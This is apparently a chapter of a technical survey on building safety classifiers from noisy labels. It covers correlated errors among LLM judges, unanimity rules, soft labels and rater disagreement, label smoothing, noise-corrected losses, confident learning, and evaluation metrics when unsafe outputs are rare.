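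In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. The human majority is a debatable standard because some of the sentences are ambiguous, but even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number of judges rose only to 2.7.

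More recent models still appear to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. On RewardBench, a general benchmark, the three averaged 92% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.56. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. At that correlation, three judges are worth 1.4 independent ones.

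Some of this correlation may come from the benchmark. If a reference label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. Suppose three judges each err independently on 3% of items and 5% of the reference labels are wrong. Their measured accuracy would be 92% and their measured error correlation 0.59, close to the RewardBench figures, even though their real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the reference labels and found that the correlation barely changed, but they report this check for a set of weaker open-weight judges, whose many real errors would mask the effect.

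The effective number can also be falsely reassuring. In the crime fiction example, a correlation of 0.10 makes three judges worth 2.5 independent ones, yet more than half of the outputs with three flags are safe. Hossain and colleagues caution that the number describes lost statistical information and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. A developer who cares about rare unsafe outputs needs separate correlations for false flags on safe outputs and misses on unsafe ones. The main figures from Kohli and from Hossain and colleagues pool all errors, but Kohli also calculated the effective number separately for each right answer, and it ranged from 1.85 to 2.40. The lowest value was for contradictions, which made up 16.5% of the items, a far larger share than unsafe outputs usually do.

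### Choosing and weighting judges that share errors

Using different kinds of judges helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07 on RewardBench. On the safety dataset, adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 2.0 to 3.1 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%. But weak judges also make more errors, which can outweigh the benefit of their independence. On RewardBench, a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok was 93.3% accurate, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel.

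Another approach is to model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) starts from the sum of log odds and adds a term for every pair of judges that both vote "unsafe". If two judges tend to flag the same safe outputs, their pair gets a negative term, so their two flags together add less to the sum than they would separately. If the judges depend on each other in the same way on safe and unsafe outputs, the pair terms cancel, and a weighted vote with adjusted weights is enough.

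They fitted the model to six judges' labels of online comments, without using true labels. It identified toxic comments with 79% accuracy, compared with 72% for a weighted vote that assumes independence and 69% for a plain majority. Six judges form 15 pairs, and the model needs two terms for each pair, one for toxic comments and one for non-toxic comments. They had chosen the comments to represent all levels of toxicity equally, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, a developer with the same number of training examples, 3,000, would have only about three unsafe ones to estimate the 15 terms for unsafe outputs.

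Kohli's results are less encouraging. The Dawid-Skene method did worse than a majority vote on one dataset, at 70.7% against 72.0%, because it treats shared errors as evidence that the judges are accurate. Weights based on the measured correlations improved results on one dataset and worsened them on another, even though Kohli used the true labels to set them. Hossain and colleagues suggest choosing the voting rule on a small trusted set. When they trained a program to make that choice and tested it on eight factuality datasets, it selected a plain majority vote for all of them. Measuring shared errors is still worthwhile for developers, but these results give them less reason to expect that a more sophisticated formula will remove those errors.

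### GuardZoo's unanimity rule

Some dataset builders avoid the calculation by accepting a label only when every judge agrees. Mo, Wen and colleagues did this in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) for GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 prompts, conversations and records of AI agents' actions from nine earlier datasets. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each labelled every item safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, chose from 15 categories of harm. Mo and colleagues kept the label when all three models gave the same answer to both questions, which happened for 20,133 items, or 62%.

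Mo and colleagues sent the other 12,327 items to trained human annotators rather than discarding them or taking the majority label. The annotators had definitions and examples of each category and assigned the final labels. These items are probably the harder cases, so dropping them would have left a dataset that makes classifiers look better than they are. Some of the disagreements may have been about category rather than safety, because the three models also counted as disagreeing when they all labeled an item "unsafe" but chose different categories.

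Mo and colleagues describe daily checks on the annotators' work but no human check of the unanimous labels. Such a check matters less for GuardZoo than it would for live traffic, because about half of GuardZoo's items are unsafe. With the error rates of the running example and the overlap from the crime fiction case, 99.9% of unanimous flags would be right at GuardZoo's prevalence, but only 42% would be right at a prevalence of 0.1%. A dataset builder who applied the same rule to ordinary chatbot traffic would accept about 1,000 safe outputs as unsafe without human review.

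The rule would also use human time poorly there. With independent judges, human annotators would read the 29,941 of the million outputs that got one or two flags and find 270 unsafe ones. If they read only the 540 outputs with two flags, they would find 243 of those 270 and have more than enough time left to check a random sample of the outputs that every judge flagged.

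## Training on soft labels when raters disagree

GuardZoo's builders asked human annotators to settle every split vote. A developer can instead use the split as a soft label to train the classifier.

### What a classifier learns from a split vote

Soft labels need no new loss function, because cross-entropy accepts any target s between 0 and 1 in place of a hard label. A classifier first computes a number z of any size, then converts it into a score p between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The slope of the loss with respect to z, called the gradient, determines how far and in which direction training pushes the score:

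gradient = p − s

Training raises a score that is below its target and lowers one that is above it. When the classifier cannot tell a group of outputs apart, it gives them all the same score p, and these increases and decreases cancel when p equals the average target. Ten such outputs with a soft label of 0.6 therefore lead to the same score as six labelled "unsafe" and four labelled "safe".

Instead of using the soft label directly, a developer can draw a hard label at random each time the output comes up in training, choosing "unsafe" with probability s. The expected gradient stays the same:

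s · (p − 1) + (1 − s) · p = p − s

Suppose the soft label s is 0.6 and the model's current score is 0.3. Training on the soft label gives a gradient of −0.3 every time. Training on a randomly drawn hard label gives −0.7 in 60% of draws and +0.3 in the other 40%, which also averages −0.3. Drawing hard labels therefore only adds variance, equal to s(1 − s), which is zero when raters are unanimous and largest when they split evenly.

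### Why the same target can produce different networks

The two methods have the same average gradient only when they start from the same weights. Each training step changes the weights from which the next step starts, and a neural network has many sets of weights with a similarly low loss. Two networks trained towards the same targets can therefore end up with very different weights.

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) compared ways of training on rater disagreement using CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each sorted into one of ten categories by about 50 people. They trained some networks on soft labels, some on one randomly drawn vote per image, redrawn on every pass through the data, and some by cycling through each image's actual votes. Peterson and colleagues had already tried sampled labels on these photographs in 2019, but Gheibi and Ghazizadeh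 kept the targets fixed to isolate the effect of how the network receives them.

With all the votes available, soft labels and random draws did about equally well. Their average cross-entropy against the raters' votes on unseen images was 0.510 and 0.505, while networks trained on the majority vote scored a much worse 0.728. When the researchers simulated having only five votes per image, soft labels scored 0.586, compared with 0.560 for random draws and 0.565 for cycling. Hard labels taken from individual votes beat soft labels in all 12 comparisons with reduced votes, but each comparison rested on five runs, too few for any of the differences to remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

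The hard-label networks also settled in flatter regions, where changing the weights raises the loss less. The highest curvature was 105 with randomly drawn hard labels and 242 with soft labels. Cycling through the votes in a fixed order led to equally flat regions, so randomness alone does not explain the difference. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh observed this link between hard labels and flatness in one type of network on one dataset, and did not derive it.

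The labels need to be redrawn often. When the researchers kept each drawn label for 50 passes, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. Their networks trained for 200 passes, but developers often fine-tune a language model for only a few. With random draws, three passes train the classifier on at most three votes per output, so soft labels are probably safer for short training runs.

### How much closer soft labels bring a model to its raters

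Cross-entropy with a soft label equals the entropy of the raters' votes plus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The entropy measures how evenly the raters split, and training cannot change it. The KL divergence measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the raters' votes and is zero when they match.

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared soft labels with majority-vote labels on three datasets, measuring both divergence and entropy. ChaosNLI has 3,113 pairs of sentences, with 100 people judging whether one sentence follows from the other. POPQUORN has 3,700 texts, each rated for politeness by about seven people. The third dataset has 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H, chosen to include many on which raters disagreed. The researchers kept a large pretrained model fixed and trained only a small network on top of it, with ten runs per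 method.

Singh and colleagues report that soft labels reduced the divergence by 32% on average. However, their results for each dataset show a 32% reduction only for the images. The reductions calculated from those results are 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for POPQUORN, so the average of the three is 20%. All three reductions were statistically significant. Accuracy against the majority label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two datasets.

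Soft labels also made the models less certain on items that divided the raters. The correlation between the models' entropy and the raters' entropy was 61% stronger on average. Most of that gain came from ChaosNLI, where the correlation more than doubled but reached only 0.28.

The gain in accuracy is more surprising than the divergence results, because a model trained to match the raters' votes should do well on a test of how closely it matches them. None of the three datasets concerns harmful text or a rare class, but Singh and colleagues still recommend collecting several labels per item as the default for safety tasks.

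### Toxic responses and Polish prompts

In an early safety application, *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) used soft labels to search for a single right answer. Each chatbot response had six labels, one each from three people, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2. A second network set the weights of the six labels separately for each response, and the soft label was their weighted average. A labeller could therefore count for more on some topics than on others.

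Their method has two optimisation loops:

1. The classifier takes a trial training step on the current soft labels.
2. The program measures the loss of this trial classifier on a set of 1,000 gold labels. It uses the group with the highest loss, where a group is a topic combined with a true label, such as toxic responses on one topic.
3. It adjusts the second network's weights to reduce that loss, and discards the trial step.
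4. The classifier takes a real training step on the revised soft labels.

The classifier was trained on 28,194 responses. On 2,000 test responses, its accuracy averaged 89.8% across the groups and was 77.8% in the worst group. Training on plain vote shares gave 85.5% and 62.6%, and training on majority-vote labels gave 79.2% and 59.6%. A classifier trained on the 1,000 gold labels alone reached 85.0% and 67.1%, so plain vote shares on the whole training set did only slightly better on average than a small set of good labels, and did worse in the worst group.

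Cheng and colleagues assume that at least one of the six labels is correct. When all six labellers miss an unsafe output, every weighting gives it a soft label of zero.

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers for Polish text that learn from plain vote shares. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, producing over 60,000 ratings. If 66% of a text's raters called it hateful, its target for hate was 0.66. The developers minimised cross-entropy, which worked better than squared error, and gave no category extra weight.

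Calculating precision and recall required hard labels, so a text counted as belonging to a category if at least 60% of its raters had put it there. But the classifier flagged any text it scored above 0.5. If 55% of raters call a text hateful, a classifier that has learned the vote share perfectly scores it 0.55 and flags it, and the test counts that as a false alarm. A developer who trains on vote shares should therefore use the same cut-off for the scores as for the votes.

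On 3,000 random prompts from Polish users, the smaller model flagged 2.8%, and annotators judged 78% of those flags correct. By that count, at least 2.2% of the prompts were unsafe, 22 times the 0.1% prevalence in the running example. If the false-flag rate of 0.63% stayed the same at that lower prevalence, a million outputs would produce about 6,300 false flags, and precision could not exceed 14% even if the model caught every unsafe output.

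These results don't show that soft labels helped, because Wróbel and colleagues left the comparison with hard labels to future work.

### Does a safety label need one answer?

Developers who train on vote shares usually believe that a split vote contains information. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that efforts to minimise disagreement assume a single ground truth, although people may disagree because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers.

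Majority votes can add noise to labels. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) imagine two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different raters. Most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second do not, so the sentences get opposite labels, even if each rater would have given both sentences the same label.

One method predicts each rater's label separately. All raters share one language model, which turns the text into a list of numbers, but each rater has a separate final layer that turns them into a label. The loss for a text is the sum of the losses for the raters who labelled it. When a single label is needed, the system takes a majority vote of the predicted labels. On seven tasks, one on hate speech and six on emotions, this did at least as well as training on majority labels. The spread of the predicted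 votes also matched disagreement among real raters better, which helps a developer choose outputs for human review.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object to soft labels because a share of votes doesn't record who disagreed. If 40% of raters call a comment toxic, a developer may want to know whether those raters include most of the people the comment targets. Jury learning also predicts individual raters' labels, but the developer chooses the make-up of the jury, such as six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit that description, predicts their votes and combines the predictions.

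When 18 online community moderators composed juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of raters therefore matters, but this result doesn't show that the new classifications were better, because jury learning aims to let the developer decide whose judgement counts.

More recent work supports the view that disagreement is partly systematic. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The study gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it saw the average ratings of all 100 people instead. Random errors would not help predict a person's other ratings, although some of the improvement may come from habits such as rating everything high.

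A developer could not get the same benefit from demographic data alone. Traits such as education, political affiliation and experience of online toxicity explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained 27%.

The opposing view is that a safety policy exists to settle such questions. A chatbot either shows an output or blocks it, and two users who receive the same text should get the same treatment. On this view, a dissenting vote is often a rater's failure to apply the policy. For example, some raters of the DICES conversations marked a response unsafe because of what the user had written, and a soft label would teach the classifier their mistake, though more weakly. HaloGuard's developers could settle nearly all the disputed labels they reviewed by applying their own policy.

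Experts don't always agree either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable consensus on whether chatbot responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to different professional frameworks rather than demographic differences. If one expert adjudicates in such a case, the labels become consistent mainly because they follow one framework.

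Some of the evidence for the two views comes from different tasks. Li and colleagues told people to rate prompts according to their own values, so disagreement was almost inevitable. A rater applying a detailed policy has less room for personal judgement, so results like theirs probably overstate how much legitimate disagreement a developer would find. But when the policy doesn't cover a question, as it didn't cover whether a chatbot may change the subject, the developer still has to choose an answer, and using a majority vote settles it without anyone examining the choice.

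Oesterling and colleagues found such choices in DICES. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education tended to call this unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less tended to call it safe. The researchers suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to a model of the majority's rules, so that the combined model flags whatever any group considers harmful.

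That protects minority views, but it could make precision very low when unsafe outputs are rare. Suppose five groups each flag a different 1% of the safe outputs in the running example. The combined model would flag about 50,000 safe outputs instead of 9,990, and precision would be at most 2%. Some of those flags may reflect reasonable objections to the policy, which the developer could address by revising it.

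Rarity is also a problem for models of individual raters. In the hate-speech dataset that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used, raters labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 4,800 random outputs would include about five unsafe ones, too few to learn how one person judges them. Grouping raters who tend to agree gives each model more examples. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this worked better on subjective language tasks than either majority labels or a separate model for each rater.

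With soft labels, developers don't have to decide how to handle disagreement until they set a threshold. If scores match the share of raters who voted "unsafe", a threshold of 0.5 enforces the majority's view, while a threshold of 0.2 lets a fifth of the raters block an output. Another option is a separate category for disputed cases, such as the "controversial" label in Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers.

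### Small doubts about many safe outputs

Suppose several raters vote on every output in the running example, and the average soft label is 0.02 for the 999,000 safe outputs and 0.8 for the 1,000 unsafe ones. The soft labels sum to 19,980 for the safe outputs and 800 for the unsafe ones, so 96% of the total weight on "unsafe" in the training targets comes from safe outputs.

The harm depends on which safe outputs receive the votes. If every safe output has a soft label of 0.02, a classifier that learns the targets scores safe outputs 0.02 and unsafe ones 0.8, and any threshold in between separates them perfectly. But the same total of 19,980 could come from 24,975 safe outputs with a soft label of 0.8, perhaps crime fiction and frank medical advice, while all the others have zero. A classifier that learns those targets perfectly gives these outputs the same score as the unsafe ones, so only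 3.8% of its flags are correct. The average soft label is the same in both cases, so a developer should read a sample of the safe outputs with high soft labels before training.

Adding raters does not reduce the safe outputs' share of the total when the targets are vote shares, because the expected share of "unsafe" votes is the same for three raters as for one. With the three independent judges from the running example, safe outputs supply 92% of the total if the developer uses vote shares as targets, but only 16% if it uses the probabilities from Bayes' rule. An output with one flag out of three gets a soft label of 0.33 as a vote share and 0.0009 as a probability. The probability is the better target if the flag was probably a mistake, and the vote share is better if one in three competent raters would call the output unsafe.

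Five raters cannot give an output a soft label of 0.02, because a single unsafe vote already makes the label 0.2. Outputs that raters are equally likely to mislabel can therefore get very different labels. If each rater has an independent 2% chance of calling a safe output unsafe, about 96,000 of 999,000 safe outputs get a soft label of 0.2 or more, and the rest get zero. A large network may memorise which outputs received a stray vote.

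Disagreement over safe outputs can also make a useless classifier's loss look close to a perfect one's. If safe outputs all have a soft label of 0.02 and unsafe ones 0.8, a perfect classifier still has an average cross-entropy of 0.0984, which is the entropy of the votes. A classifier that gives every output the same score, 0.0208, has a loss of 0.1011, only 2.7% higher. A developer watching the loss could easily miss the difference. Subtracting the entropy leaves the KL divergence, which is zero for the perfect classifier and 0.0026 for the useless one. Measuring recall on unsafe outputs with gold labels would reveal the failure even more clearly.

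### Label smoothing

Label smoothing also replaces hard labels with numbers between 0 and 1, but it ignores both the raters and the content of the output. Szegedy and colleagues introduced it for image recognition in 2016 to discourage networks from becoming overconfident. For two classes, the smoothed target is

s = (1 − ε) · y + ε / 2

where ε is a small number that the developer chooses. If ε is 0.1, every "safe" label becomes 0.05 and every "unsafe" label becomes 0.95. A cake recipe and a borderline answer about medication get the same 0.05 if both have the label "safe".

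This modest change has a large effect on scores for a rare class. If the original labels are correct, a smoothed classifier should give an output a score of 0.9q + 0.05, where q is the output's true chance of being unsafe. The lowest score is then 0.05, or 50 times the prevalence in the running example. An output with a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsafe would score 0.051, and one with a one-in-100 chance would score 0.059. A developer can reverse the formula to recover q, but small errors in the score then become large relative errors in the estimated risk.

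Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared label smoothing with the raters' own soft labels and with plain majority labels on photographs. The average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy was 6.0 percentage points with smoothing and 1.9 with soft labels. The correlation between the network's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was 0.21 with smoothing, 0.29 with majority labels and 0.39 with soft labels, so on this measure smoothing was worse than leaving the majority labels unchanged.

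## Correcting the loss for known labelling error rates

A developer who knows the labeller's miss rate m and false-flag rate f can correct the loss so that training on noisy labels aims at the classifier that gold labels would have produced. Label smoothing, by contrast, moves every target towards the middle by the same amount, however often the labeller is wrong. The loss correction assumes class-conditional noise, meaning that m and f are the same for every text. A later section covers errors that depend on the text.

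### What a classifier learns without a correction

Let η be the true probability that an output with a given text is unsafe. An "unsafe" label can come about in two ways. Either the output is unsafe and the labeller catches it, with probability (1 − m)η, or the output is safe and the labeller wrongly flags it, with probability f(1 − η). Adding the two gives

probability of an "unsafe" label = f + (1 − m − f)η

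In the running example this is 0.01 + 0.89η. A classifier trained with cross-entropy learns this probability instead of η, so it gives a plainly safe output a score of 0.01 and a plainly unsafe one a score of 0.90. Solving for η converts a score back into a risk:

η = (score − f) / (1 − m − f)

A score of 0.02 then means a 1.1% risk, and 0.50 means a 55% risk. To flag outputs that are more likely unsafe than not, a developer should set the threshold at (1 − m + f)/2, which is 0.455 here.

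The conversion matters more at low thresholds. Suppose a developer wants to send every output with a risk above 1% to a human reviewer. The right threshold is 0.0189. A threshold just below 0.01 would flag every output, because even a harmless one, such as a recipe, scores 0.01.

Low scores are also very sensitive to mistakes in f. If the developer believes that the false-flag rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, a plainly safe output appears to have a risk of 0.11%, slightly more than the true average risk across all outputs.

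When m + f equals 1, η disappears from the formula because the labeller flags safe and unsafe outputs equally often. No correction can then recover any information about η from the labels.

### The unbiased loss

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, built the correction into training. They looked for a loss that, averaged over the labeller's errors, equals the loss under the true label. Call the corrected loss A when the label is "unsafe" and B when it is "safe". For an unsafe output and a safe output respectively, A and B must satisfy

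(1 − m) · A + m · B = loss(unsafe)

f · A + (1 − f) · B = loss(safe)

where loss(unsafe) and loss(safe) are the ordinary losses under each label. The solution is

A = [(1 − f) · loss(unsafe) − m · loss(safe)] / (1 − m − f)

B = [(1 − m) · loss(safe) − f · loss(unsafe)] / (1 − m − f)

If a classifier gives an output a 0.01 probability of being unsafe, the ordinary cross-entropy is 4.605 under an "unsafe" label and 0.010 under a "safe" one. With a miss rate of m = 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of f = 0.01, the corrected losses are A = 5.121 for an "unsafe" label and B = −0.042 for a "safe" one. If the output is really safe, the labeller flags it 1% of the time, and the average corrected loss is 0.01 × 5.121 − 0.99 × 0.042 = 0.010, which matches the ordinary loss under the correct label. If the output is really unsafe, the labeller flags it 90% of the time, and the average is 0.9 × 5.121 − 0.1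 × 0.042 = 4.605, which also matches.

The gradient of the corrected loss is p − 1.112 for an "unsafe" label and p + 0.011 for a "safe" one, so training behaves as if the targets were 1.112 and −0.011. The correction moves the targets outward from 0 and 1, the opposite of label smoothing. A safe output gets the target 1.112 in 1% of cases and −0.011 in the other 99%, which averages to zero, while an unsafe output's targets average to one.

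No score can reach a target below 0 or above 1, so a large network that memorises its training labels can lower the loss without limit. It does this by pushing the score of every flagged output towards 1, including those flagged by mistake, and every other score towards 0. *SIGUA* (2018) states that flexible models trained with this correction reach negative losses and overfit, and describes a variant that stops the loss from going below zero.

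The correction also increases variance. The gap between A and B equals the ordinary gap between the two losses, divided by 1 − m − f. In the running example, this makes the gap 1.12 times as large and the variance caused by labelling errors 1.26 times as large. With m = 0.5 and f = 0.4, the gap would be 10 times as large and the variance 100 times as large. The error bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove grows in the same way as m + f approaches 1.

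Even at the running example's milder error rates, the correction removes the bias but not the chance variation. Suppose the classifier cannot tell apart 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are unsafe. The labeller flags about 109 of them, compared with 100 if all were safe, but chance moves the count by about 10 either way. The corrected estimate of the risk therefore has a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.1% risk being estimated.

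On an artificial dataset, the methods of Natarajan and colleagues kept accuracy above 88% with 40% of the labels flipped. Their theory assumes the error rates are known, but in their experiments they chose the rates by cross-validation. If the labeller never flags a safe output, f is zero and the same formulas cover unsafe outputs whose labels are missing, as *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) points out.

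### Backward and forward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, applied the idea to neural networks with any number of classes. They collect the error rates in a transition matrix T, which for the running example is

| | Labelled safe | Labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe output | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Unsafe output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Backward correction multiplies the losses for the possible labels by the inverse of T. With two classes, this gives A and B above. The matrix form lets a developer include several categories of harm, for example when raters often confuse harassment with hate.

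Forward correction changes the prediction and keeps the loss function the same. The classifier's score p estimates the risk η. During training, p is converted into the predicted chance of an "unsafe" label, f + (1 − m − f)p, which is then compared with the label. The loss can't be negative, and computing it doesn't require inverting a matrix. The guarantee is weaker because the corrected loss no longer equals the true loss on average at every score, but with enough data its minimum is still at the right classifier.

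Forward correction has a simple interpretation with cross-entropy. The gradient for an "unsafe" label is p − q, where

q = (1 − m)p / [f + (1 − m − f)p]

This is Bayes' rule, with the classifier's own score as the prior probability. If the classifier estimates a 0.1% risk that an output is unsafe and the labeller flags it, q is 8.3%, which is the precision of the labeller's flags in the running example. Training then treats the flag as a soft label of 0.083 rather than 1. If the classifier's estimate was 50%, the flag becomes a soft label of 0.99.

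Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections by flipping labels in several datasets, including one of film reviews labelled positive or negative. When they flipped 5% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other, the accuracy of one network trained with ordinary cross-entropy fell from 86.7% to 58.1%. With the true error rates, backward correction raised accuracy to 82.1% and forward correction raised it to 80.9%. When they flipped only 5% and 10%, ordinary training reached 85.0% and neither correction added a full percentage point.

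Forward correction usually worked better on photographs. With heavy noise on CIFAR-10, a 14-layer network reached 57.6% accuracy without correction, 75.2% with backward correction and 84.5% with forward correction. Under light noise, backward correction did slightly worse than no correction. Patrini and colleagues suspect that inverting the matrix, or the changed shape of the loss, makes training harder.

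All of these tests measured accuracy on classes of similar size. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare unsafe outputs, so we can infer little about them from a gain of under one point at error rates close to those in the running example.

### Anchor points

A developer can measure m and f on gold labels (covered in a later section) or try to estimate them from the noisy labels alone. The usual way to estimate them relies on anchor points, which are outputs that certainly belong to one class. By the formula for noisy labels, a classifier trained without correction should score a certainly unsafe output 1 − m and a certainly safe one f. Patrini and colleagues therefore train such a classifier, estimate m as one minus its highest score and f as its lowest score, and then train again with the corrected loss.

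Estimating the error rates this way requires the first network to predict the noisy labels accurately and anchor points to exist. With estimated instead of known error rates, accuracy on the heavily corrupted film reviews was 77.0% for backward correction and 73.0% for forward correction, still above the 58.1% without correction.

Clear anchor points for a rare class are hard to find. Patrini and colleagues usually took the example at the 97th percentile of scores, because the maximum depends on one extreme example. In the running example, 99.9% of outputs are safe, so the output at the 97th percentile is almost certainly safe. A perfect classifier of the noisy labels would score it 0.01, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the labeller misses 99% of unsafe outputs. Patrini and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with CIFAR-100, where each class makes up 1% of the images.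 The percentile worked very poorly, possibly because each class had so few images, so they went back to the maximum.

Using the maximum score overestimates the miss rate unless the classifier recognises a type of output that is almost always unsafe. If the clearest type it has learned is unsafe only 60% of the time, its highest score is 0.544 instead of 0.90, and the estimated miss rate is 46% instead of 10%. Overconfidence causes the opposite error. A network that has memorised a few flagged outputs may score them 0.99, which would give an estimated miss rate of only 1%.

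*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) avoids anchor points by comparing each example's label with the labels of its two nearest neighbours. If all three examples share a true label and the labelling errors are independent, the labels behave like three judges' votes on one output. The chance that all three labels are "unsafe" is then π(1 − m)³ + (1 − π)f³. Together with the chances of one and two "unsafe" labels, this determines π, m and f. The method uses far more of the data than methods that rely on a few extreme scores. However, an unsafe output surrounded by similar safe ones violates the main assumption, that neighbours share a true label, as happened in the audit of safety datasets by Zhu, Wang and colleagues.

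### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong, and which ones. For safe and unsafe outputs, the procedure is:

1. Train a classifier by cross-validation, so that every output gets a predicted probability from a model that did not train on it.
2. Average the predicted probability of "unsafe" over the outputs labelled "unsafe". This is the threshold for "unsafe". Calculate the threshold for "safe" in the same way.
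3. Count an output as truly unsafe if its probability of "unsafe" reaches the first threshold, and as truly safe if its probability of "safe" reaches the second. If it reaches both, choose the class with the higher probability. If it reaches neither, leave it out.
4. Scale the counts to match the number of outputs with each label. The result is an estimate of the prevalence, the miss rate and the false-flag rate.
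5. Remove the outputs whose label conflicts with the count, and train a new classifier on the rest.

The separate thresholds handle classes of unequal size. In the running example, a model that perfectly predicts the noisy-label probabilities gives a threshold of 0.084 for "unsafe" and 0.98991 for "safe". Unsafe outputs have a 0.90 probability of an "unsafe" label, and safe outputs have a 0.99 probability of a "safe" one. Both probabilities exceed their thresholds, so the method puts every output in the right class and finds every wrong label.

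But a safe output clears its threshold by only 0.00009. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method tolerates prediction errors as long as each probability stays on the right side of its threshold, but hardly any real classifier is that precise. If small errors pushed half of the safe outputs below 0.98991, the method would leave them out. It would then estimate that 15% of the labeller's flags are correct instead of 8.3%, and that the prevalence is 0.19% instead of 0.1%.

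Northcutt and colleagues tested confident learning on CIFAR-10 by randomly flipping labels at rates that depended only on the class, which is exactly what the method assumes. It outperformed seven other methods. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a poor match between the errors that confident learning finds in CIFAR-10 and those that people recognise.

Such detectors can harm a rare class. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) used artificial data in which one class made up 10% of examples and each class contained five wrong labels. The ten examples that an uncalibrated detector ranked as most suspect all came from the smaller class, because the model was less confident about that class in general. After calibration on separate examples, the detector picked suspects from both classes. Calibration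 also helped on a benchmark of 19 text and tabular datasets. Their version of confident learning ranks labels by the model's average confidence in them and omits the original method's per-class thresholds, so the original may be less affected. When unsafe outputs are rare, cleaning could remove the few correctly labelled unsafe examples along with the false flags.

### AUROC and balanced error under noise

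Some measures need no estimated error rates. The chance of an "unsafe" label rises steadily with η, so sorting outputs by one also sorts them by the other. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, show that the classifier with the best AUROC on noisy labels also has the best AUROC on gold labels. The same is true of balanced error, the average of a classifier's own miss rate and false-flag rate. If a is the share of "unsafe" labels that are wrong and b the share of "safe" labels that are wrong, then

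AUROC on noisy labels = (1 − a − b) × true AUROC + (a + b)/2

In the running example, a is 91.7% and b is 0.01%, so a perfect classifier gets an AUROC of 0.541 on the noisy labels, and random guessing gets 0.5. Classifiers with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.95 get 0.533 and 0.537, which is the right order but only one twelfth of the true difference. Even in a test on a million outputs, with 10,890 flagged, the standard error of each figure is about 0.003, so chance could hide a large improvement.

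Most developers of output classifiers don't want to minimise balanced error either. When one output in 1,000 is unsafe, balanced error weights a single miss as heavily as 999 false flags. The classifier that minimises it flags every output whose risk exceeds the 0.1% prevalence. It would flag outputs with a 0.2% risk, even though 499 out of 500 of those flags would be false.

Precision and recall are misleading when measured on noisy labels. A classifier that flags exactly the 1,000 unsafe outputs has a measured precision of 90%, because the labeller called 100 of them safe. Its measured recall is 8.3%, because the 9,990 safe outputs that the labeller wrongly flagged count as misses. Probabilities learned from these labels are also wrong, since they run from 0.01 to 0.90 rather than from 0 to 1. A developer can correct the metrics and the probabilities, but only with the error rates m and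 f. Menon and colleagues show that balanced error is essentially the only measure of its kind that a developer can optimise without knowing these rates when the noise can take any class-conditional form. If the two rates are equal, a developer can also optimise ordinary classification error without knowing them.

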